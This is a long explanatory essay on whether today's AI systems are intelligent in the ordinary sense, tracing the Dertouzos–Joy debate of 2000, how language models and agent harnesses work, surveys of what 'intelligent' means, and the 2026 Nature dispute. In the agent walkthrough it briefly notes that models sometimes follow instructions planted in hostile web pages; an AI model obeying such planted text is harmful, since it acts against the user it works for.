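# Are today's computer systems intelligent in the ordinary sense, and what breakthroughs would self-reproducing or superior machines need?

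## The claim of 2000 and how today's systems work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines able to do things that require intelligence in people. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers and philosophers have argued about whether any such machine is intelligent in the ordinary sense of the word, and what machines would need to copy themselves or outdo the people who built them. In September 2000, Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), summed up the sceptical view in *Not By Reason Alone*, a column in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that the computer systems of the day were "not intelligent in the normal sense of the word", and that researchers could not see any technologies on the horizon that would make them so.

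Dertouzos was answering Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired* that April, Joy (2000) had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) shared a danger that bombs lacked, because their products could copy themselves. He took from the inventor Ray Kurzweil the idea that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility, and from the roboticist Hans Moravec the idea that superior robots would squeeze people out, much as North American mammals once displaced the marsupials of South America. He also projected that by 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that from there it was "only a small step" to a robot species. He proposed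 "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up certain lines of inquiry altogether.

Joy did not think that the machines of 2000 were intelligent either. He wrote that in all his years of designing software and microprocessors, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. The two men disagreed about what more computing power would bring and how much warning anyone would get.

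### The argument, premise by premise

Most of the column is about bad forecasting. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor over many users, and the Pentagon's research agency built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to save money on computers for its contractors. Both projects succeeded for a reason that neither had aimed at: they let people share information. The passage on intelligent machines takes up a single paragraph, and its argument comes to this:

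1. Present computer systems are not intelligent in the normal sense of the word.
2. The technologies that would make them so are not in sight.
3. Faster machines need not be smarter, let alone able to reproduce themselves.

Therefore research should go on, and people should wait to find out whether anything more than imagination supports the dangers.

The third premise is the main argument against Joy, who based his date of 2030 almost entirely on a projection of computing power. Dertouzos remarked that moving your arms faster will not make you brighter. The first two premises support waiting, because there is no hurry if machines lack intelligence and nobody knows how to supply it. But they describe the systems and the research horizon of 2000, and the case for waiting weakens as soon as either premise stops being true.

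The column is also a little awkward because it denies that people can see where technology is heading, then relies on what they can see ahead. Dertouzos put the point more carefully in January 2001, when he and Kurzweil continued the dispute in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He now wrote that there was no basis for asserting either that machine intelligence would be achieved or that it would not. Admitting ignorance is easier to defend than a forecast, but it makes the advice to wait look riskier. Waiting for evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives before the harm, and Joy had argued that the breakthrough to self-replication might come suddenly.

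In the same exchange Dertouzos said that intelligence, as people conventionally use the term, centres "on our ability to reason, even imperfectly, using common sense". His own laboratory had systems that could handle spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin on limited topics such as the weather or airline bookings, but he refused to call them intelligent. He thought that using the word for every advance that "mimics a tiny corner of human behavior" would distort the language. His standard therefore includes some breadth as well as reasoning and common sense.

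Other critics of relinquishment gave different reasons. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, also had a low opinion of existing machines. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the common sense of a five-year-old. But they gave more weight to governments, courts and protesters, who had already slowed nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, thought the dangers were quite feasible and wanted narrower prohibitions, such as one on devices that could replicate in a natural environment.

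Dertouzos's doubts were typical of expert opinion. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) reported a poll of specialists at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000. The specialists rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

### What "intelligent agent" meant then and means now

Dertouzos objected to what he called "hyperventilation about intelligent agents". In computing, an agent is a program that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out towards a goal. The computer scientists Jennings and Wooldridge defined it as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. By "autonomously" they meant only that the system acts without direct human intervention and controls its own internal state. The earlier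 *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties as requirements: autonomy, the ability to communicate with other agents, timely reaction to changes, and some initiative in pursuing goals. A program that only shows an icon when new e-mail arrives does not qualify under the definition in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (1998), because it cannot act flexibly. None of these definitions mentions common sense, and a program could meet all of them without being intelligent in Dertouzos's sense.

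A typical product of the time was mySimon, a "shopping bot" that compared prices across online stores. The reporter Ashley Dunn tested it for the Los Angeles Times in *Search Bots Can Ease Very Real Frustrations of Online Shoppers* (1999). Toys R Us was selling a Pokémon game cartridge for $29.99, and mySimon found it at eleven other stores, for as little as $19.99. But when Dunn looked for a carpet steam cleaner that one retailer was featuring on its home page, mySimon and four rival bots all failed to find it. The internet publisher CNET still agreed in January 2000 to pay $700 million in stock for the company (*CNET Acquires mySimon*).

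Researchers had promised software that would do much more than list prices. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, written at British Telecom's laboratories in 1999, Nwana and Ndumu gave the example of a personal travel agent, a program that would arrange a trip from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast by negotiating with the software of airlines, hotels and railways. The program would first have to discover which services existed and exchange messages with them in a common language. Both sides would also need an "ontology", an agreed formal vocabulary, so that "first leg" meant the same thing to each. Somebody would have to build translators for the airlines' old databases. Once the program had a plan, it would have to watch for strikes and bad weather that might disrupt it. Planning was the only part they thought researchers had under control. Their verdict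 on five years of progress was "a rather gloomy one".

By 2026 the definition of an agent had barely changed from Jennings and Wooldridge's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes general-purpose AI agents as systems that "autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals", and its model of an agent has four parts: perception, planning, memory and execution. The underlying technology has changed, and so has the range of goals that a person can give an agent.

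### How developers make a language model

Present-day agents are built around a language model. This is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Big models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion. The function takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

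The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. Training software then feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and computer code, and compares each prediction with the token that really came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token:

penalty = −ln p(actual next token | the tokens before it)

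If the network gives the right token a probability of 25 per cent, the penalty is 1.39. At 50 per cent it is 0.69, and at 100 per cent it is zero. The software uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to shrink the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

A network learns grammar and facts such as capital cities by learning to predict the next word, without anyone entering them by hand. It can reliably give a high probability to the word that follows "the capital of Australia is" only if its weights somehow encode which city that is, and training pushes it to encode every other regularity that helps with prediction. Learning these regularities from text is the largest difference from the agents of 1999, whose designers had to supply the vocabulary and most of the procedures themselves.

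After this first stage, the model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with five more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a task, and a person or a program scores them. The software then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more probable. Scoring is simplest where a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. Models that have had a lot of this training tend to write out long stretches of working before they answer, trying one approach and dropping it for another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after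 the initial training, including ways for a model to use more computing power while it produces an answer.

People often say that such systems "only predict text". That describes a model well after the first stage of training, but is at best half right after reinforcement learning. The model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, but the probabilities now favour the kinds of output that scored well in training, rather than estimating what a writer would have put next.

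When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights. Many people then use copies of the same weights, and their conversations don't change them. The text that the model takes in does change, and the limit on its length is called the context window. Current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some can take in a million or more, which is the length of several long novels. The model can use a document written after its training ended while that document is in the window, but once the document drops out, no trace of it remains in the weights.

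### One request, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions by connecting the model to tools such as a web browser or a calendar. To use Nwana and Ndumu's example, suppose a traveller outside London types, "Get me to Boston for a meeting at nine on Tuesday, non-stop, for under £900."

1. The harness puts together one long text. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes from earlier sessions, and the traveller's request.
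2. The model processes that text and produces tokens one at a time, each of which joins the text before the model computes the next. The first few hundred are working: the meeting starts at nine, so the flight has to land on Monday. Then comes a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a flight search for Monday, London to Boston, non-stop.
3. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and pastes the results into the context window. The model has no other contact with the airline.
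4. The harness runs the model again on the longer text. Perhaps the cheapest flight leaves at eight in the morning, and the traveller's calendar shows an appointment at ten. The model's next output passes over that flight and calls for details of a later one. This cycle of output, action and result may go round three times or several hundred. If the window fills up, the harness typically replaces the older material with a summary.
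5. Before spending money, a cautious harness stops and asks. The traveller looks at the flight and the price and approves them, and the harness submits the booking.
6. The model produces a message with no tool call in it, which the harness treats as the end of the job. It may save a note to a file ("prefers non-stop flights") to paste in next time. The weights are exactly what they were at the start.

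The agent in this example works without an agreed ontology. Nwana and Ndumu had thought the need for one was perhaps the main obstacle to getting such systems to work together. The agent can use the page that the airline wrote for human customers and infer from the surrounding words what "first leg" means. This openness also creates a weakness that the older, closed systems mostly lacked. Text from a web page enters the same context window as the traveller's instructions, so the model sometimes follows instructions planted in a hostile page.

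### Which premises concern words and which concern facts

Dertouzos's first premise depends on both what systems can do and what people mean by "intelligent in the normal sense." Testing can show how a system handles an unfamiliar task, but not what the phrase means. In 2000 hardly anyone needed to separate the two questions, since a program that is defeated by a carpet cleaner falls short on almost any definition. With a system that can book the trip, the definition may decide the answer. One person might require only the reasoning and common sense that Dertouzos named. Another might also require lasting learning, or the life among other people that Brown and Duguid thought shapes human judgement. They could therefore disagree about whether a system is intelligent even if they agreed about every test result.

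The second premise is mostly a factual question, and partly a historical one, about which methods existed in 2000 and whether anyone could have foreseen where they led. But it also depends on the standard for intelligence set in the first premise. Anyone who sets a higher standard will tend to find that the decisive technologies are still missing.

The third is nearly a truism as worded, since a faster machine is not necessarily a smarter one. The factual question is whether more computing power has in practice brought more ability, and what else was needed. Whether machines can reproduce themselves is also a factual question, once the terms are clear, and self-reproduction does not require intelligence. Kurzweil pointed out in his exchange with Dertouzos that computer viruses already copied themselves without being very intelligent, and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in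 the late 1940s how a machine could in principle build another like itself. Evidence can also settle whether machines surpass people, but only after somebody has specified the tasks and conditions.

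## What people ordinarily mean by "intelligent"

Dertouzos appealed to the normal sense of "intelligent", and the obvious way to find that sense is to ask people who use the word. The British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, rejected this approach in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that if the meanings of "machine" and "think" lie in common usage, it is hard to avoid concluding that a Gallup poll could settle whether machines can think. He called this conclusion "absurd" and replaced the question with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person.

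Turing confuses what a question means with what its answer is. A poll could show that English speakers call a disease contagious when it passes from person to person, but not whether a particular disease does so. So Turing was right that a poll cannot settle whether machines think, but he was hasty in giving up on usage as a guide to meaning.

Polls about what a word means are limited because people can use words well without being able to define them. Someone who can reliably tell a clever remark from a lucky one may explain the difference poorly. It therefore helps to look at what speakers will and won't call intelligent, as well as at the definitions they offer.

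### Ryle's account: a skill, not a hidden act

In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) pointed out that a good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either of them intelligent. We keep the word for the people responsible for their performance. "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them," he wrote. Someone who acts intelligently is trying to get things right, and is ready to notice mistakes, build on successes and learn from other people's example.

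This is why one performance is never enough to show whether someone is intelligent. Ryle imagined a drunk at a chessboard who makes the single move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The onlookers attribute the move to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he would not make it again in the same position, and he could not describe the threat to his king. Their verdict depends on what he could and would do in other circumstances, which other people can test.

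Ryle also separated intelligence from habit. An adult walks along a pavement out of habit, without minding each step, and each performance copies the one before. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind is walking intelligently, testing each foothold and keeping any trick that works. Ryle said that such an agent "is still learning", because each performance changes the next.

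His target was a picture of the mind that he called the intellectualist legend, on which an act is intelligent because a private act of thinking comes first and steers it. He argued that the picture leads to an infinite regress:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an intelligent act of thinking precedes and guides it, such as recalling a suitable rule.
2. People can do this thinking well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer might call to mind a cooking recipe.
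3. So the thinking must itself be intelligent if it is to make the rescue intelligent.
4. By the first step, it then needs an earlier act of intelligent thinking about what to think.
5. That act needs another before it, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently. The supposition in the first step is therefore false.

A second version of the argument is that knowing a rule is different from being able to apply it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) described a stupid chess player whose clever opponent tells him every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all but may still play stupidly, because he has to see which maxim fits the position, and a further maxim about choosing maxims would raise the same problem again.

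Later philosophers objected that the guiding knowledge might be a standing state of mind rather than an act of thinking. Nobody performs a state, well or badly, so the regress would not start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle was attacking the act of considering instructions, and critics who bring in mental states beg the question against him. Either way, the regress rules out only a preliminary act that must itself be intelligent. Inner machinery is still possible, because we don't judge whether a nerve cell fires intelligently.

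On this account, a machine's intelligence depends on whether it picks out what is relevant, catches its errors and does better next time. It isn't obvious how far a model with frozen weights can do the last of these. A program doesn't lack intelligence simply because no private act of thought comes before its output. Nor do the pages of working that a language model writes before answering make the answer intelligent, since the working can be silly too.

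### What people list when somebody asks them

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues ran the best-known study of what laypeople mean by "intelligent". Sternberg first reported the work in *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), and the team published it in a journal the next year. They asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts and other laypeople then rated the behaviours. In a third experiment, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent each was.

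The team used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. According to Sternberg's (1985) summary in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, the laypeople's ratings fell into three groups: practical problem-solving, including reasoning logically and seeing all sides of a problem; verbal ability, including speaking clearly and conversing well; and social competence, including admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world at large. The experts' ratings produced much the same groups.

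Sternberg thought the findings supported a proposal by the psychologist Ulric Neisser that people have a prototype, a rough picture of an ideally intelligent person, and call others intelligent to the degree that they resemble it. If this is right, there is no fixed set of requirements for being called intelligent, and no sharp lower limit.

The prototype describes a person, though, which matters when people apply it to machines. In people, the listed traits tend to occur together. Participants whose self-descriptions were closer to the ideal also tended to score higher on an IQ test. Someone who hears a stranger talk fluently and to the point can therefore guess, with fair success, that the stranger also reasons well. Until recently, nobody had to decide whether to call something intelligent if it conversed superbly but might lack the other traits.

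In 2020, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues asked 402 young adults in the United States "what does being intelligent mean to you?" (*Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, 2023). Participants mentioned problem-solving but emphasized knowledge more. They used knowledge to explain intelligence, but not the other way around. This emphasis is hard to reconcile with Ryle's insistence that stupidity and ignorance are different things. Perhaps knowledge is the easiest part of intelligence to notice and name. People who mention it first may still refuse to call someone intelligent who has only knowledge, as they do with the chess player who knows every maxim.

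Sternberg warned that the agreement he found was culturally limited. Sternberg and Kaufman note in *Human Abilities* that some cultures do not share the Western emphasis on mental speed, and the Chewa people of Zambia treat obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence. "The ordinary sense" in Dertouzos's claim is the sense common among English speakers in countries like his own.

### What researchers said in the winter of 2024–25

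Dertouzos was giving researchers' meaning of the word as well as the dictionary's. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) later surveyed what researchers mean by it, with complete answers from 303 people in fields that included language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science. Respondents ticked the criteria that mattered to their own use of "intelligence", then those they thought current systems based on language models lacked.

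| Criterion | Relevant to "intelligence" | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (making sense of new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
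| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

Only 29 per cent of respondents agreed that current systems were intelligent, though about 40 per cent expected future systems built on similar technology to be. When respondents picked out the intelligent things from a list ranging from human adults to amoebas, language-model systems ranked between ants and amoebas.

The survey's findings on criteria are more useful than its verdict on machines, because the choice of criteria hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage, while the verdict did. About 77 per cent of senior researchers said the systems were not intelligent, while about 56 per cent of students and 48 per cent of postdoctoral researchers said they were. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent technology were also more likely to think it already existed. This might be wishful thinking, or people who see promise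 in the systems might choose to work on them. The sample leaned heavily towards Western academics who cared enough about the subject to answer, and another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it. Some who finished objected that intelligence comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no question cannot capture.

Højer and colleagues gathered the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, so the 29 per cent reflects opinions of that winter's chatbots and should not be applied to the systems of December 2026. Opinions about what counts as intelligence, such as ranking generalisation above having a body, should change more slowly.

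Public opinion about machines shifts easily even when the machines don't change. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing. Some watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched nothing. All then rated how far such models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the "companions" video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and the effect appeared again in a study of 604 people nine months later. Participants rated particular capacities, not intelligence itself. Still, if five minutes of video can shift the ratings, a poll is a poor way to find out what a machine can do, and Turing's remark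 is right about that much.

### Knowledge, consciousness, rationality and agency

Some disputes about intelligent machines are really about a related idea. Knowledge is the easiest to distinguish from intelligence, because a person can be well informed and still silly. Rationality, in the everyday sense of believing and acting as one's reasons require, also differs from intelligence. A brilliant gambler may ruin himself with a betting system he has good reason to distrust, while a less intelligent person keeps to a budget.

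Whether intelligence requires consciousness is more contentious. Only 35 per cent of the researchers in the survey counted consciousness as relevant to intelligence, so a sceptic who requires it is using a stricter sense than most of them. But everyone whom ordinary speakers have called intelligent has presumably been conscious, so ordinary usage gives little guidance on whether a system without consciousness could count as intelligent.

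The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued since 2023 that present AI has agency without intelligence. By agency he means, roughly, a system's ability to interact with its surroundings, act without direct outside control and adapt what it does. In his view, engineers have found ways to complete tasks successfully without intelligence, rather than building minds. A dishwasher similarly gets plates clean without washing them as a person would.

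Floridi's thesis fits the dishwasher very well, because the machine's makers reduced the job to hot water in a closed box, which requires no judgment. The thesis is harder to apply where nobody has simplified the job beforehand. If a system copes with obstacles its makers did not foresee and corrects its own errors on the way, Floridi needs some ground other than the results for saying that it lacks intelligence. That ground cannot be a missing inner ingredient that never shows. *The Concept of Mind* argues that if intelligence depended on such hidden causes, nobody could have told clever people from stupid ones, and people plainly can. Floridi's better reply is that the lack does show, in strange failures that no intelligent person would commit. His thesis is then a prediction about behaviour, which tests can support or undermine.

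Others think AI systems fall short in agency itself. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, a cognitive scientist who writes as luccogzest grants that many AI systems can break a task into smaller goals and revise their plans. But the paper argues that they differ from human-like agents because people also generate, rank and abandon their own highest-level goals. For example, a traveller decides to visit a friend, whereas an AI booking agent is told to arrange the trip. This is compatible with Floridi's view because he sets a much lower bar for agency. However, the ordinary notion of intelligence doesn't obviously require choosing one's own goals, since a clerk who does ingenious work on assigned tasks is still clever.

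### Five hard cases

Cases in which success and intelligence seem to come apart show which features speakers actually care about.

| Case | What it gets right | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic, faster and more reliably than people | It follows one fixed procedure and does nothing else |
| Chess program | Beats grandmasters, even from unfamiliar positions | Its skill stops at the edge of the board |
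| Crow | Solves some new physical problems, sometimes with tools | Some feats may be inherited habits |
| Encyclopedic memoriser | Recites facts and rules without error | Cannot tell which of them applies |
| Clever Hans | Tapped out correct answers to sums | Took the answers from his questioner's movements |

The calculator resembles Ryle's clock, and most people would attribute any intelligence to its designers. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, extends this to all present AI, arguing that any intelligence in a machine belongs to its creators unless the machine is an artificial organism. This is convincing for a calculator, whose designers could do every sum themselves, if slowly, but less convincing for a chess program that easily beats the people who wrote it. Teachers also shape their pupils' skills, but we still attribute those skills to the pupils.

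The chess program also passes the tests that Ryle's drunk failed, as it would find the winning move again and would find others in different positions. People hesitate to call it intelligent because its abilities are so narrow. Crows have a far wider range, and people readily call them clever although they cannot talk. In 2002 researchers at Oxford reported that a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Other scientists later found that crows of this species ordinarily bend twigs when making tools, so Betty may have been inventing less than it first appeared. The finding lowered the estimate of her intelligence because it suggested that she was acting from habit, which Ryle distinguished from intelligence.

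Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when his questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. The horse had learned to stop tapping when he saw tiny movements that people made without noticing. He had a real and subtle skill, but not the one his audience credited him with. A test score can mislead in the same way when a system gets the right answers without using the ability being tested.

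Four ingredients come out of the cases and the surveys together:

- Competent behaviour: success that is neither luck nor borrowed, and that would continue if the circumstances changed.
- Understanding: grasping what the facts and rules are about well enough to see which of them matter.
- Breadth: competence over many kinds of task, including practical and social ones.
- Learning: getting better through experience, so that one attempt improves the next.

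Generalisation and adaptability, which researchers favour most, involve all four ingredients. Reasoning belongs partly to competence and partly to understanding. The evidence does not establish how much of each ingredient a thing needs to count as intelligent, and if the word works by resemblance to a prototype, there is no exact amount. A crow, for example, has some of each ingredient, though less than a person has.

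### Whether the standard has moved

Enthusiasts often complain that sceptics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, November 2025), Deni Ellis Béchard reported a friend's claim that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of 2025's AI humanlike if they could have tried it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as mechanical once a machine acquires it, to keep humanity special. Chess is the standard example. People had treated skill at it as a sign of thinking, but it lost much of that importance after IBM's program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

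But people can drop a test for intelligence without changing what they mean by the word. Chess had seemed a good test because a person who plays it well usually reasons well about other things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superbly and do nothing else, so people who then stopped relying on chess had learned that it was a worse test than it had seemed. The criteria for intelligence have been fairly steady. Sternberg and Kaufman report that experts asked to define intelligence in 1921 stressed the ability to learn and the ability to adapt to the environment. Experts in 1986 repeated both and added the capacity to understand and control oneself. Adaptability was still near the top of the researchers' list in the winter of 2024–25.

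The complaint is fair against some later demands. Béchard mocks the demand that a machine do doctoral-level mathematics, write prize-winning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market, since hardly any person could do all that. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is also far more than people ordinarily mean by "intelligent". Even a general demand for creativity goes beyond the ordinary sense. When Sternberg had laypeople and professors rate behaviours, most groups saw intelligence as closer to wisdom than to creativity.

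Dertouzos named no pass mark for his own standard, so a sceptic can always point to a lapse in common sense, and an enthusiast to a display of it, without changing the standard. Fixing the test and the pass mark beforehand, and trying both on people as well, would remedy this.

Turing expected usage to drift the other way. He predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Dertouzos still disputed such claims in September 2000. If people loosen the meaning of "intelligent" far enough, machines will eventually count as intelligent without having improved, so a fair comparison between 2000 and 2026 has to use the same meaning for both years.

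### When the dispute is only about a word

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Suppose two people disagree about whether a system is intelligent, and neither can use the word "intelligent". If they still make different predictions about how the system will handle an unfamiliar job, they have a factual disagreement. If they agree on every prediction and on how the system works, they may be disagreeing only about the word.

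luccogzest thinks that much of the public argument is of the second kind, and that a sharper definition would not help, because understanding comes from a theory of how a system works. That is good advice for cognitive science. But ordinary speakers have a use for the word that needs no theory. An employer who hears that an applicant is intelligent expects good work on tasks that nobody has yet described. The word licenses an inference from what somebody has done to what they will manage next, and whether the inference is safe for a given machine is a question of fact.

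Money sometimes depends on how a term is defined. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised a contract under which some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence. If OpenAI declares that it has, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim. Even with every test result, the panel would still have to decide what counts as artificial general intelligence.

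## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough

Nobody examines a colleague's brain before calling her intelligent. We go by what she says and does, and the simplest case for calling a machine intelligent asks for the same treatment:

1. We credit people with intelligence on the evidence of what they say and do.
2. Some machines now say and do things that would earn a person that credit.
3. The same evidence deserves the same verdict, unless there is a relevant difference between the two cases.

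Therefore those machines deserve the credit too.

The second premise is factual, and it is far easier to defend now than in 2000. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third premise, particularly what counts as a relevant difference. A computer runs on silicon and had no childhood, and engineers built it to produce this kind of output. Sceptics have to explain why any of these differences should matter if the behaviour is equally good.

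### The Nature commentary and its critics

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen defended the argument in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They started from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They required strong performance in each of a broad range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. When we judge other people, they wrote, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). No single test is conclusive for a person, but evidence accumulates. They concluded that present systems have general intelligence, and that we attribute it to individual people on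 much weaker evidence.

The commentary also argues that critics disqualify machines on grounds they would never apply to anyone else. Language models do not set their own goals, but people would call the Oracle of Delphi intelligent even if all it did was answer questions correctly. The models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio. The models also need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year.

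These replies work against anyone who treats a body or fast learning as a strict requirement for intelligence, but less well against someone who counts both as part of the breadth that the definition demands. Daniel Story pointed out in the comments at Daily Nous that the four authors define general intelligence by comparison with human abilities, then call it anthropocentric bias to count the human abilities that involve moving a body. The chess example has a similar weakness, because we can infer little about how well someone plays chess from how long they took to learn it, but quite a lot about how they will cope with a game they have never seen.

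The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objected within days in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He argued that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just the tasks that take intelligence. He also thought it too broad, because defining intelligence by tasks would include a good simulation of it, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal would include pyrite. He holds that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to the next, and that skill at mathematics or language follows from intelligence but is not intelligence itself.

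The circularity is easy to repair by listing the tasks. The point about what intelligence consists of is more serious, but it doesn't tell us who has intelligence, since we have to infer other people's concepts and reasoning from how they do the same sorts of task. Feser answers that we already know computers don't have it. He compares a program to a stage magician, whose tricks cannot be real magic, however astonishing, because they rely on sleight of hand and illusion. In his view, a program likewise responds only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so it can only simulate intelligence.

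The comparison works for magic because magic, by definition, excludes sleight of hand. We have no similar list of methods that intelligence excludes, and we know rather little about the methods our own brains use. So Feser's case depends on his claim about symbols and meanings, which he takes from the philosopher John Searle. His case also implies that no performance could ever count in a machine's favour, because he would treat each improvement as a more convincing simulation.

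Other replies dispute the evidence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published in cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, objects that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. This challenges the second premise, and more testing could answer it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the commentary for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which has its own associations.

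Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, challenged the third premise in the comments at Daily Nous. He argued that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we look for the best explanation of that behaviour and should use everything we know. We know that a person giving good answers is using a human brain, and that engineers built the computer to give such answers. He compared this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that fruit grew on a plant, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing fakes.

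Maudlin is right that background knowledge is relevant, and it is why nobody trusts an exam result once the answers have leaked. But "grown" describes how a thing came about, so even a perfect fake fruit was not grown. Whether the fake is nourishing is a different question, because a laboratory could test it and might find that it is. The dispute is over whether "intelligent" is more like "grown" or more like "nourishing".

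### The imitation game

The most famous version of the argument from behaviour comes from Turing's 1950 paper, which describes a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man pretends to be the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to decide which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

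Scholars still argue over whether the machine in Turing's imitation game should imitate a woman or simply a human being. In the standard version, a person and a machine each try to convince an interrogator that they are the human. The interrogator may ask about anything, and Turing's examples included a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate has understood a subject or learnt it "parrot fashion".

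People often say that a machine passes Turing's imitation game if it fools interrogators 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure comes from a separate prediction and is not the game's criterion. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The difference matters because some quite weak performances come close to 30 per cent.

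### How language models have done

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the standard test with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from an online panel. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Bergen of the Nature commentary.) They released the first results in 2025 and published them with a longer test in May 2026. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, knew that one was with a person and the other with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was which. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

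Some models got only some background information and a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. They later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5.

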